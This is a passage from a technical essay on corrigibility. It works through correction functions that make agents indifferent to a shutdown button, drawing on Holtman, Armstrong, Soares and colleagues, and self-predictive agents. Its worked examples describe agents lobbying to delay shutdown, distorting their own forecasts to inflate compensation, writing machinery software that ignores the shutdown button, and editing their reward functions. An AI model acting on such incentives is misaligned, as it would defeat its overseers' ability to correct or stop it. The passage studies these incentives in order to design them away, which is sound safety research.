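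This works even when the agent knows about the button press in advance. Holtman stresses that the factory agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of when the press will happen. The prediction usually makes no difference to the agent's choice, because the value is the same before and after the press.

### Related payments

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a nearly identical extra reward to an agent that switches from an old reward function to a new one. It equals the highest total reward the agent could have expected from the old function, minus the total it now expects from the new one. They prove that the agent acts optimally for the old function before the switch and for the new one afterward.

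Their example shows what the subtraction does. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to guests it judges to be adults, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the guests are adults, and judging by looks is right two times in three. At the door, the robot loses a point if it asks to see ID. A human checks guests 1% of the time, and the robot also loses a point if the check finds a mistake. At the bar, it gains a point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses a point for serving a guest without one.

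If the robot maximises the sum of both rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, which earns an average of 0.99 points a guest, against about 0.50 for going by looks. The payment added when the robot moves to the bar cancels out the expected bar earnings. Only the penalties at the door still count, and these average 0.005 points a guest if everyone gets a wristband and about 0.003 if the robot goes by looks. So the robot goes by looks at the door, and at the bar it still serves everyone who wears a wristband.

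Armstrong and O'Rourke point out one weakness, which is that an agent would expect to gain and lose nothing by deleting the compensatory reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which would give the agent a small reason to keep the compensatory reward and would probably not change its behaviour.

The situation from which an agent calculates its compensation also matters. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version of indifference in which the reward for shutting down equals the value the system would expect in the state where the button is pressed. The system may still have an incentive to avoid that state, or to turn itself into an agent without a button, because the reward doesn't make up for what it loses on the way there. The paper suggests setting the reward to the value the system would expect if it avoided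 shutdown altogether.

Holtman's f_c is also calculated from the situation after the press, so it compensates the agent for the change of goal but not for the press's other effects. If people pressed the factory's button by cutting the power for a day, the agent would still count the missed production as a loss.

### A factory that never closes

The arithmetic is simplest if the factory runs forever with a discount factor of 0.9. Petrol production earns 20 a step, which gives a total discounted value of 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200. Electric production earns 10 a step, which gives 100.

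Suppose the press is due at the end of the present step, and one act of lobbying would delay it by one step. The uncorrected agent compares:

- ten petrol cars: 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 110
- nine petrol cars and lobbying for delay: 18 + 0.9 × (20 + 0.9 × 100) = 117

The delay replaces one step of electric production with one step of petrol production. This gains the agent 10 points on the next step, or 9 after discounting. Lobbying loses it 2 points, so the agent lobbies for a net gain of 7.

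The correction function calculates a payment of 200 − 100 = 100, which brings the value at the press to 200. The corrected agent compares:

- ten petrol cars: 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200
- nine petrol cars and lobbying for delay: 18 + 0.9 × (20 + 0.9 × 200) = 198

The agent now gains nothing from delaying the press, and it would lose 2 points by lobbying for either a later or an earlier one.

In this factory, a designer could have fixed the correction at 100 beforehand. Any value between about 78 and 122 would have been enough, because lobbying reduces the agent's reward. But a fixed correction only works while the factory stays as it is. Suppose the agent adds a second assembly line that can build only petrol cars, ten a step. Petrol production is now worth 400, while electric production is still worth 100. A fixed correction of 100 would bring the value at the button press to only 200. Delaying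 the press by one step would then gain the agent 40 + 0.9 × 200 − 200 = 20 points, or 18 after discounting, so it would lobby again. The correction function would instead add 300, leaving the agent nothing to gain from lobbying.

The 100 or 300 points exist only in the agent's calculations. Nobody has to supply cars or money to match them, and they don't affect what the agent builds after the press.

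### Three corrections in simulation

Holtman tested f_c in the 25-step factory at five lobbying powers, along with two corrections based on the formula of Soares and colleagues. That formula covers a single action before the press, so Holtman extended it to many actions in two ways. Both go back to the last step before the press and calculate the two expectations from there, given the action the agent took. Only one keeps the conditions "no press" and "press".

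| Lobbying power | With the conditions | Without the conditions | f_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | lobbies for delay | no lobbying | no lobbying |
| 0.5 | lobbies for delay | no lobbying | no lobbying |
| 1.0 | lobbies for delay | brings the press forward to step 4 | no lobbying |
| 2.0 | lobbies for delay | brings the press forward to step 2 | no lobbying |
| 5.0 | lobbies for delay | brings the press forward to step 1 | no lobbying |

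With f_c, the agent builds ten petrol cars in each of the first six steps and switches to electric cars as soon as people press the button. The uncorrected agent lobbied at all five levels of lobbying power.

The version with conditions fails because the simulated agent has perfect foresight. In the step before the press, it is certain the press will come, so "no press" has probability zero. A conditional expectation divides by the probability of its condition, which here means dividing zero by zero. Holtman's simulator replaced the undefined result with zero, but neither zero nor any other constant gives the agent the right compensation.

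Armstrong warned of this division by zero in 2010 and recommended a quantum measurement partly because the agent can never be certain of the result. The small chance of failure on the wire serves the same purpose. An agent with imperfect foresight would rarely be certain that the button will be pressed, so the division by zero may be less common outside the simulator. Holtman's f_c avoids the problem without any random event by taking the situation after the press as given and calculating what agents with two different goals would earn from there.

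Leaving out the conditions removes the division by zero but creates a spurious bonus. The calculation replays the last step before the press and scores it by both reward functions. If the agent was lobbying, it built nine petrol cars in that step. These count as +18 under the normal reward and −18 under the shutdown reward, so the subtraction adds 36 points unrelated to the agent's future. Discounting gives the agent an incentive to get this bonus as early as possible.

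The endless factory shows why only the stronger agents lobby for it. If the agent builds ten petrol cars in the last step before the press, the spurious bonus is 40. The payment is 40 + 0.9 × 100 = 130, which is 30 too much. Collecting the extra 30 one step sooner is worth 3 points at the time of the press. To have a full ten-car step just before the press, the agent must lobby two steps ahead, when those 3 points are worth 2.43. Each act of lobbying loses the agent 2 points, so it lobbies if one act brings the press forward by a whole step. At a lobbying power of 0.5, it would need two acts and would lose more than it gained.

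### Agents that learn what to value

The people at the factory replace one complete goal with another, but in 2015 Armstrong was mainly interested in an agent that learns its values gradually, for example by asking questions. The values such an agent already has while learning may lead it to avoid certain questions or to phrase them so that it gets a convenient answer.

In the paper's example, "Cake or Death", an agent gives equal probability to two views of what is right, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask for clarification first. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because their expected value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the cake's is 0.5.

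If the agent uses these mixed values to judge what it would do after asking, it will choose not to ask. Half the time it would learn that cake is right and bake one, which is worth 0.5. The other half it would cause three deaths, which is worth 1.5. The average is 1, less than the 1.5 it gets by not asking. Armstrong's first remedy is to have the agent judge each future by the values it will have in that future. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

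This isn't enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it knows that it will hear "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask. Armstrong therefore adds a condition called conservation of expected ethics. For every action, the probability the agent now gives to a set of values must equal the probability it expects to give them later, so an agent that knows it will hear "cake" must already value cake.

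The condition also has to hold given any fact the agent might learn. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other but doesn't yet know which, and that if it asked, it would be told "the right one is the harder one". The probability that cake is right is one half whether or not the agent asks, so the simple condition holds. But asking would lead the agent to make one unit of the right thing, worth 1, while not asking would be worth 1.5. The stronger condition rules this out because it requires the agent to already regard whichever option turns out to be harder as the right one.

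Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition and thought it might be too strict to be useful. The paper's more practical alternative was to adjust the agent's reward when it switches from u to v. The agent's present values don't need to account for its later ones, because the adjustment cancels the gain or loss whenever the values change. The adjustment doesn't affect whether the agent ends up with good values, which Armstrong considered the much bigger part of the problem.

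### When the agent can change its own estimates

The agent calculates its compensation from its own expectations, so it could increase the compensation by distorting them. Shortly before a button press in the endless factory, it might adopt a forecasting method that overestimates petrol production at 250 and underestimates electric production at 80. Its compensation would then rise from 100 to 170. Armstrong described this problem in a 2016 blog post, *Double Corrigibility*. The agent has to use the distorted forecasts for its later decisions, which limits how much it will distort them but doesn't remove the incentive.

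Another of Armstrong's posts, *example of double indifference*, describes an agent whose utility function u is 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Before the toss, its operators will replace u with v, which reverses the two values. The agent's current estimator assigns heads a probability of 0.5, so the compensation would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the agent expects a total of 0.5.

The agent can first replace its estimator with one that is certain of heads. When the goal changes, this new estimator would calculate a compensation of 1 − 0 = 1. Its present estimator still gives the coin itself an expected value of 0.5, for a total of 1.5, so the agent expects to do better if it damages its ability to predict. Armstrong then adds a favourable bet on tails that the damaged agent would refuse, but the compensation is large enough that the agent damages its estimator anyway.

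*Double Corrigibility* proposes a second payment for any change of estimator. Let ρ be the present estimator, ρ′ its replacement and C the total of all future compensation for changes of goal. The agent receives

E_ρ(C | ρ→ρ) − E_ρ(C | ρ→ρ′)

This is the compensation the agent expects if it keeps ρ minus the compensation it expects if it switches to ρ′, both according to its current estimates. In the coin example, that is 0 − 1 = −1, which cancels the gain.

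Armstrong soon replaced this formula with the one in *Double indifference is better indifference*. When the agent changes its estimator, the new formula subtracts all the compensation the agent expects to receive after the change, then adds back the compensation the old estimator would calculate for the same future changes of goal. The agent can still benefit from a more accurate estimator that helps it make better decisions, but not from one that merely inflates its compensation. In the coin example with the bet, the agent now protects its estimator.

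The formula also has to subtract later compensatory rewards. Otherwise the agent could adopt a bad estimator just to receive the reward for changing back. The definition is therefore recursive, with each compensatory reward depending on later ones.

Some changes of estimator require no additional compensation. Suppose the agent could switch to an estimator that will have the result of the coin flip. Under the current estimator, the new one is equally likely to calculate a compensation of +1 or −1, so the expected compensation is 0, which matches the current estimator's own figure. Armstrong calls estimators sequentially unbiased if each one's estimate equals its expectation of the next one's estimate, and argues that the original compensation is then sufficient. This condition resembles the conservation of expected ethics, but applies to predictions instead of values.

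The second payment requires an estimator that can sensibly estimate its own future estimates and those of any estimator that might replace it. In the coin example, Armstrong assumes that the old estimator knows exactly what the new one would conclude, but notes that this is not valid in general because it skips over self-referential statements. Armstrong also leaves for later work whether the sums of payments converge in general. Holtman's factory agent does not face the self-reference problem, because its forecasting machinery lies outside the modelled world and nothing the agent does can alter it.

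## Making sure the recursion has a solution and can be computed

Armstrong left open whether the recursive rewards that compensate for changes of estimator always add up to a finite total. Holtman's reward function for the factory agent is also recursive, but for a finite run, a program that evaluates it always terminates.

### Building the parts in order

A programmer can write the functions in an order where none uses a later one. R_S comes first because it only counts cars. The safety term g comes next. In Holtman's full design, g measures how well an agent with the goal R_S would do from the present situation, so it needs only the values under R_S. Adding g to R_N gives R'_N. The correction function f then compares the values under R'_N and R_S, both of which the programmer now has. R comes last and combines the pieces.

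A value also depends on what future agents do, and a future agent might hold a different goal, possibly R itself. This doesn't make the recursion circular, because that goal is evaluated at a later step. Every call either moves forward in time or stays in the same step and moves to an earlier function in the order. The 25-step factory allows only 24 moves forward and at most four moves to an earlier function within each step, so the recursion must end. This argument would fail if the agent could install a goal that used its own value in the present step, so the model has to exclude such goals.

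### Working backward from the last step

The same order gives an algorithm with three passes, each running from step 25 back to step 1. One pass finds the best actions and values under R_S, and another does the same for R'_N. Subtracting the first set of values from the second gives f. For the last three steps, with g at zero, the results are:

| First step after the press | Value under R_S | Value under R'_N | f |
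|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 24 | 19 | 38 | 19 |
| 23 | 27.1 | 54.2 | 27.1 |

The last pass uses these numbers to plan for R. If the press is due at the end of step 23, the agent will get 10 for electric cars at step 24, 19 from f, and 0.9 × 10 for the final step, for a total of 38. It would also get 38 without a press. Making ten petrol cars at step 23 is therefore worth 20 + 0.9 × 38 = 54.2, and making nine cars and lobbying is worth 52.2.

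Each pass tries every action in every situation and weighs every situation that could follow. Three passes take roughly three times as much work as planning for the uncorrected agent. Goal changes add more work because, if the agent could hold any of m goals, it would need a value for each pairing of a goal used to score outcomes with a goal used to choose actions. That makes m² values per situation, or 100 for ten possible goals.

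The number of situations matters far more than the number of passes. In Holtman's model, each world state records the entire past. With five actions and 25 steps, about 3 × 10¹⁷ sequences of actions are possible. But the factory's future depends only on the step, the balance of lobbying so far and the state of the button, which allow fewer than 4,000 combinations. Holtman's simulator uses several optimisations and ran every simulation in the paper's figures in under two seconds on one processor core. This is little evidence that the computation would be fast for a real factory, where nobody could list the situations.

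### Breaking ties

When several actions are equally good, the definition of the agent must also specify how it chooses among them. Suppose the factory agent could install a goal under which an electric car scores 2, the same as a petrol car, so that its successor would have no preference between them. Under the present goal, the successor would score 20 per step by making petrol cars but only 10 by making electric ones, so the value of installing the new goal depends on how the successor breaks the tie.

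Holtman's basic definition doesn't specify which of the best actions the agent picks. The simulator keeps all the tied actions and, when it scores a future, assumes the agent takes the one that is worst by the scoring goal. It would therefore count 10 per step here, and the agent would reject the new goal. Holtman's proofs instead use a fixed rule, such as choosing the alphabetically first of the shortest command sequences. They need a fixed rule because they show that two agents take exactly the same actions, and agents with identical options could still act differently if each broke ties at random.

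### When there is no last step

Backward induction starts from the last step, and a factory that runs forever has no last step. If the factory always builds petrol cars, it faces the same situation at every step, so its value V must satisfy V = 20 + 0.9V. Here V appears in its own definition, but the equation has exactly one solution, V = 200.

The discount factor makes this work, as a simpler equation, V = 1 + kV, shows:

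| k | Solution | Repeated substitution, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, … (approaches 2) |
| 1 | none | 1, 2, 3, … (grows forever) |
| 2 | −1 | 1, 3, 7, … (grows forever) |

The last row is the most misleading. An agent that receives only positive rewards can't have a negative value, but minus one solves the equation, so a program that solved it by algebra would return minus one without reporting an error.

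Holtman's definitions allow a discount factor of 1, which works for a run of 25 steps. If the factory ran forever with that discount factor, the values under both goals would be infinite, and f would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

A reward that includes the agent's own present value counteracts discounting. Suppose a designer adds k times that value to the petrol reward, so that V = 20 + kV + 0.9V. If k is 0.05, the value doubles from 200 to 400. At 0.1 there is no solution, and at 0.2 the solution is −200. Holtman's f avoids this because it uses the values of agents with other, simpler reward functions.

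Changes of goal can also give the recursion too many solutions. For example, an agent in a factory that runs forever might have either a petrol goal or an electric goal. At each step, it can keep its goal and earn 1 point, or switch to the other goal and earn 3. Points count only toward the goal it has when it earns them.

If the agent expects all its future selves to keep their goals, keeping is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and switching is worth 3, so it keeps its goal. If it expects them all to switch, it also expects to get its own goal back every second step. Switching is then worth 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 15.8, while keeping the goal for one more step is worth 1 + 0.9 × 15.8 = 15.2, so it switches. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, and the equations don't determine which one the agent will have.

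In a finite run, the ambiguity disappears. The agent switches in the last step because 3 is more than 1. One step earlier, keeping is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 and switching is worth 3, so the agent keeps its goal. The same reasoning applies to every step before that.

Holtman's proof for the corrected agent also covers endless runs. It expands the definitions into infinitely long formulas and replaces terms in one until it matches another. This assumes that the formulas have values. Holtman also assumes that agents with the goals R_S, R'_N and R all keep those goals, so each value must satisfy an ordinary Bellman equation. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, each equation has a single solution, so the formulas do have values.

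### Other ways of combining rewards

A designer might care about a factory's worst step, best step or average instead of the discounted sum of rewards. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* that many such measures still have a Bellman equation. A program must be able to compute the measure by taking in the rewards one at a time and updating a few running statistics. The discounted maximum needs only one number, updated as max(r, γ · m), where r is the reward and m is the discounted maximum of the rewards that follow. The average needs a count and a sum, and the variance also needs a sum of squares.

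The equation has only one solution if the update is contractive, meaning that it shrinks the difference between any two values of the statistic to at most a fixed fraction of its original size. The maximum is contractive only with discounting. Without it, the equation for the endless petrol factory is V = max(20, V), which every number from 20 upward satisfies.

These results are about evaluating a given policy. To find the best policy, Tang and colleagues assume that one policy is best from every situation, which may not be true for some measures. Suppose an agent maximises its average reward. It first receives 0, and then chooses between a single reward of 10 and ten rewards of 9. At the start, the ten rewards are better, because they bring the average to 90/11, or about 8.2, while the single reward brings it to 5. If the agent recalculates after the first step, counting only future rewards,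 it prefers the single reward, which averages 10 rather than 9. The agent therefore has to plan for the fact that it will later prefer a different option, even though nobody has changed its goal.

Randomness adds another difficulty, because an agent that cares about the maximum reward must track the whole distribution of outcomes. For example, if two steps each independently give a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, the expected maximum is 7.5, but the maximum of the two expected rewards is 5. With a discounted sum, the agent can track expected values alone, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

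Holtman's correction also relies on rewards being summed, so that adding a constant to one reward adds the same constant to the total. Suppose the agent instead maximises its largest discounted reward, and expects 20 under its normal goal. After the press, its best plan earns 0 now and 30 a step later, which is worth 27 after discounting. The correction is 20 − 27 = −7, but it only lowers the first reward from 0 to −7 and leaves the maximum at 27. The agent would still gain 7 from a press, so it would have a reason to cause one. A designer who changes how rewards combine therefore needs a new correction function, even if the Bellman equation still holds.

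### Policies that select themselves

Everitt and colleagues rule out the 3 points for switching goals by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the record of modifications. But in their model every action also selects the next policy, so it isn't obvious that the definitions make sense.

A policy assigns an action to every possible history, so two actions and three histories allow 2³ = 8 policies. If an action could contain any policy, there would have to be at least as many actions as policies, which is impossible because there are always more policies than actions.

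In the model, actions therefore select names of policies. The names could be program texts, which an interpreter turns into policies. Some policies will have no name, and the best one might be among them. With infinitely many names, there are also infinitely many actions, and there may be no best one, just as there is no best option among those worth 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on.

Theorem 20 shows that a best policy exists anyway. The proof removes the self-modifications from a policy and keeps only what the agent and its successors do to the world. The resulting policy has the same value as the original and uses only a finite set of actions. Discounting limits how much the distant future can matter. With γ at 0.9 and scores between 0 and 1, everything after the first 44 steps adds less than 0.1 to a total that can reach 10. With finite actions and discounting, an earlier theorem guarantees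 a best way of acting in the world. An agent that acts this way and always reselects its own policy is optimal in the full model.

Theorem 21 adds the missing name, p*, for the policy that takes the best action in the world and then selects p*. This self-reference is harmless because returning a name doesn't require running the program it refers to. The new name also gives every other policy an extra option, but none of them can use it to do better, since a policy's value depends only on what happens in the world.

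The theorems establish that the best policy exists but give no practical way to find it.

### A reward for doing the opposite

In this model, the environment responds to what the agent does, not to what its policy would do. Without that restriction, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent can go left or right and earns 1 point for doing the opposite of what its policy selects. If the policy selects left, going right is better, so the policy isn't optimal. The same problem arises if it selects right. Repeatedly switching the policy to the better action alternates between the two forever.

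Something similar could happen in the factory if inspectors read the agent's program and based their decision about the button on what they predicted the agent would do.

Allowing the policy to randomise restores a solution. Let p be the probability that the policy goes left, and let the reward for an action be the probability that the policy picks the other one. Going left then earns 1 − p and going right earns p. The only solution is p = 0.5, where both actions earn 0.5 and the policy gains nothing by switching between them.

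A reflective oracle finds such solutions in general. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which lets it avoid contradictions.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the oracle to choose between actions, such as left and right. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with a probability above one half if left is worth more, and below one half if left is worth less. It then asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half, and goes left if the answer is yes. In the opposites game, an oracle that always answered yes would make right the better action, so its answer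 would be wrong. The only consistent oracle answers yes half the time, which makes the two actions equally good and so permits a random answer.

They prove in Theorem 22 that if a program with access to the oracle can simulate an environment, then such a program can also carry out an optimal policy for it, provided the program may randomise. The proof first computes the values by cutting off the future after m steps and letting m grow, which works because discounting makes the remainder as small as needed. Optimal policies without randomness always exist, but a program with the oracle typically can't compute them. If it could, an environment with the same oracle could predict the agent's move and punish it.

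No physical computer contains a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that ordinary programs can approach its answers with an endless series of improving guesses. Someone running such a program can't tell from it when the current guess is good enough, so the result shows that the definitions are consistent but doesn't give engineers a method.

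### Predicting behaviour instead of planning it

Full planning is infeasible for a real agent even where a unique solution exists. Planning about self-improvement is even harder, because an agent with limited computing power can't work out what it would decide with more. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) proposed that the agent learn to predict its values from its own history.

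At each step, the agent calculates how much discounted utility followed each of its earlier actions. Recent actions have had less time to produce utility, so the agent scales their totals up. With γ = 0.9, for example, three steps at 0.5 each add up to 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.355. Dividing by 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 gives 5, the discounted value of earning 0.5 forever.

The agent adds these figures to its record as if it had observed them. It then searches for the program that best explains the whole record, with a preference for short programs. That program predicts both the world and the agent's future values, so the agent can take the next action with the highest predicted value without simulating its later decisions. Hibbard argues that there is no circularity, because an agent with a limited history and limited resources learns only an approximate model of itself. The calculation is finite,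 but it takes so much computation that a real agent would have to approximate it.

This saves planning but makes the correction function harder to compute. Computing the factory's f requires the value of building electric cars after a press, and before the first press the agent has no record of doing so. It would have to generalise from other experience, and any error would directly affect the correction. Hibbard expects that safety claims about such agents may have to rest on statistical confidence instead of proof.

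*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) gives self-prediction a stronger theoretical footing. It starts from AIXI, the standard theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans by exhaustive search, and no computer can run it. The paper's variant, Self-AIXI, keeps the weighted mixture of environments but replaces the search with a second mixture, over policies that might describe its own behaviour. After each action, it gives more weight to the policies that predicted the action well.

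Self-AIXI estimates what each action would be worth if the agent afterward behaved as its self-model predicts, then takes the best one. Each choice is therefore a small improvement on the predicted behaviour. The self-model then learns from that choice, and the next choice improves on the updated prediction.

The main theorem is that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's shrinks to zero over time. In experiments with practical approximations of both agents, the self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

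One of the theorem's two assumptions is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those its self-model considers. This is demanding because the policy depends on the self-model. Catt and colleagues leave it to later work to find interesting classes of policies that satisfy this assumption.

Their other assumption, which they call "sensible off-policy", limits how badly one unusual action can turn out. Consider how far the agent's value falls short of the best possible. Even after the action that leads to the largest shortfall, the expected shortfall may be at most 1 + α times what it is along the agent's usual path. If the agent could then gain less than β by improving a single action, its total shortfall is less than

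β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

With γ at 0.9, the bound is 10β if α is 0 and about 18β if α is 0.05. The formula gives no bound once α reaches 1/9 because, as with V = 1 + kV, the guarantee requires a multiplier below 1. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds outside exotic cases.

### An agent that doesn't trust itself

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, is much less satisfied with the second assumption and says that it essentially assumes the conclusion. In the paper's "sink or swim" example, an agent wants to reach another island and swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. The best plan is obviously to jump in and swim.

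Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. An agent that plans its whole route knows it will swim, so it jumps. A self-predicting agent that has never been in the water might estimate only a 40% chance that it would swim. Jumping is then worth 0.4, so it stays on the shore and never gathers the evidence that would correct its estimate.

The first assumption is easier to repair. With a reflective oracle, an agent can include its own policy among the possibilities it considers. The 2025 paper on limit-computable grains of truth also uses reflective oracles to construct a self-predictive agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, in answer to a question from Catt and colleagues.

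Wyeth's version of the agent plans only one step ahead and uses a single predictor for both its actions and observations, whereas Self-AIXI uses two separate ones. This makes little difference to what the agent can learn. With a reflective oracle, the single predictor and the separate pair agree up to a constant factor, so each agent can eventually learn what the other assumes from the start.

Predicting its own actions does help an agent when something interferes with them. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms makes it misbehave. AIXI assumes it will always carry out its plans, so it would keep returning to those rooms, intending to behave properly this time. A self-predicting robot can learn from its record that its plans fail there and stay away. But this requires it to doubt that it will carry out its plans, and the same doubt keeps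 the agent in the other example out of the water.

Wyeth tried to show that the agent would do almost as well as a full planner if it assigned a high enough probability to continuing to choose actions by its present method. He later marked the theorem as broken because the proof didn't account for the fact that the agent may undervalue actions it never takes. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, though a version of it might hold with a special kind of oracle. For now, neither agent has a convergence proof that deals with sink or swim.

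Self-prediction also doesn't make an agent corrigible. In the car factory, an agent with an accurate self-model would predict its switch to electric cars after the button press. If it still scored that future by its petrol goal, it would expect the same loss as a realistic planner and have the same reason to lobby.

A rigorous theory of agents that are part of their own environment would amount to a theory of how to design superintelligence, and Wyeth hopes that alignment would follow as a corollary. Wyeth suggests next studying cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine pursue a reward that only the person knows. Reflective oracles seem to Wyeth a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence. They would therefore suit a person and a machine of equal ability, but not people deciding whether to switch off a machine more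 capable than they are.

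## Checking that the agent keeps the correction when it can rewrite itself

A correction function can cancel the utility an agent would lose from a button press only if the agent still has the function when the button is pressed. The factory agent might lose it earlier, by editing its own code or letting someone else edit it, and its successor might then lobby just as the uncorrected agent did. Soares and colleagues proved that the corrected agent in their three-step model would give up nothing to avoid losing the correction function.

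### The correction refunds the damage

In one example, an agent starts a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. The agent can write software that safely stops the machines when people press the shutdown button, or software that ignores the button. Suppose the safe version takes a little more work, which lowers the agent's normal utility from 100 to 99. If the machines keep running after a press, its shutdown utility falls from 0 to −1,000.

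| Software | Normal utility if nobody presses | Shutdown utility after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts the machines | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the shutdown button. The correction subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutdown, so an expected loss of 1,000 adds 1,000 to the correction. The two cancel, and the agent chooses based only on the one point it gains from extra work.

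Theorem 6 generalises this. If one action is better by the normal utility function and another is better by the shutdown utility function, the agent takes the first, even if its advantage is tiny and it scores far lower on shutdown utility. The agent would therefore not give up any normal utility to preserve its shutdown behaviour when it adds hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own source code.

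Soares and colleagues expected this to be harder to repair than the incentive to let bad luck trigger the button, because the correction relies on the refund to produce indifference. Before a press, the agent is supposed to act exactly like one with the normal goal, and such an agent would take the extra point. The fourth condition for corrigibility (build only successors that obey shutdown commands) therefore conflicts with the fifth (otherwise pursue the normal goal) until somebody decides how much of the normal goal the agent should sacrifice to meet the fourth. Giving the fourth absolute priority is a bad answer, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They add that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure, but still leads the agent to act as if it had false beliefs and to take bad gambles.

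### Moving the reward function into the world

Holtman attributed part of this result to the model, where the utility function is what he calls "Platonic", meaning that it lies outside the modelled world and nothing can alter it. The agent therefore has no reason to protect it. Holtman no longer fully holds this view, and now attributes the failure mainly to the formula's use of conditional probabilities where it needed a counterfactual comparison.

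Holtman's own model, as in the factory example, keeps the reward function inside the world. A state is written r x, where r is the function stored in the agent's computing core and x is everything else, and the state one step later is s y. If anything has overwritten the stored function, s differs from r. The agent's policy is

π*(r x) = the action a that maximises Σ p(r x, a, s y) · [ r(r x, s y) + γ · V(r, s y) ]

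and the value of a situation, scored by any reward function c, is

V(c, r x) = Σ p(r x, π*(r x), s y) · [ c(r x, s y) + γ · V(c, s y) ]

Both sums run over every possible next state s y, and p gives its probability. This is the realistic value function again. It uses c to score outcomes throughout, while the function that determines the actions can change from r to s at any step.

The model has no special rule for self-modification. An edit is just an action after which s may differ from r, and there is no distinction in p between a robot arm, a person reading the agent's messages and a program that rewrites the agent's code. Some parts of the agent, including its search procedure and discount factor, are outside the world, so the model can't represent an agent that edits them.

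### Which edits the corrected agent refuses

Holtman tested the agent with f_c in a 15-step version of the factory. At step 3, the agent could change one number in its reward function while building the usual ten petrol cars.

| Number the edit would change | New values the agent is indifferent to | New values it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Score of an electric car before the press (originally 1) | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 |
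| Score of a petrol car after the press (originally −2) | 0.5 | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 |

The agent is indifferent to an edit that wouldn't change what it builds. If an edit scored petrol cars at 0.5 after the button press, electric cars would still score higher, at 1, and the factory would switch to them as planned. If petrol cars also scored 1, the two would tie, and at any higher score the successor would keep building petrol cars. Holtman calls a new function "materially different" if it leads the successor to actions that no longer maximise the original function. The agent refused every edit that produced such a function.

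The second row is surprising because, before the press, this agent builds cars exactly as if its goal would never change, yet it still protects a number that matters only after the press.

### Why it protects the shutdown reward

Holtman's proof compares an ordinary action with one that has the same effects but also replaces R_S with a materially different function, R_S⁺. Until people press the button, both courses of events earn the same. The difference appears at the press, in state x, where the agent's original reward function gives these values:

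- without the edit: V(R_S, R_S x) + V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)
- with the edit: V(R_S, R_S⁺ x) + V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)

The first term in each line is the reward the agent will actually get after the press, scored by the original R_S. The other two terms, which make up f_c, describe imaginary agents that hold unedited copies of R'_N and R_S, so the edit doesn't change them. The edit lowers the first term, because a successor that maximises something materially different from R_S scores lower on R_S.

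In the factory that never closes, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the edit raises the score of a petrol car after the press from −2 to 2. The successor would build ten petrol cars a step forever, which is worth −20/(1 − 0.9) = −200 under the original R_S. The value at the press is 100 + 200 − 100 = 200 without the edit and −200 + 200 − 100 = −100 with it, so the agent expects to lose 300 points by making the edit.

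The proof requires only that the press has some chance of happening, but the incentive to keep the correction is weaker when that chance is smaller. If there is a 1% probability of a press at the end of the present step and none later, the edit has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 × 300 = 2.7 points. The agent would therefore gain by making the edit if somebody offered it two extra petrol cars, worth 4 points, in return. The proof also assumes that the edited successor would itself be corrigible, with R_S⁺ in place of R_S.

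The agent protects R_S because the last term of f_c measures what an agent with the original R_S would have earned from the same situation. The in-world model alone doesn't produce this result, because if the last term measured what the agent's actual successor would earn, it would fall along with the first term, and the refund that Soares and colleagues found would return.

For the same reason, Holtman's proof, which concerns damage to the agent's own reward function, doesn't cover the heavy machinery. Machines that ignore the button are part of x, so the imaginary agent has them too. If they reduced the value of electric production from 100 to 50, the value when the button is pressed would be 50 + 200 − 50 = 200, as before. The correction still compensates the agent for damage to the rest of the world.

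### Three constraints

The simulated agent was willing to make harmless edits, and a long series of them would complicate any proof. Holtman therefore gave the agent a tie-breaking rule. Among equally good actions, it picks one that is certain to leave the stored function exactly as it is, if there is one. The assumptions behind the earlier proof, that the agent follows R'_N before the press and R_S afterward, then become three constraints:

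- **C1:** In every situation, an agent that stores R, R'_N or R_S takes an action that is certain to leave its stored function unchanged.
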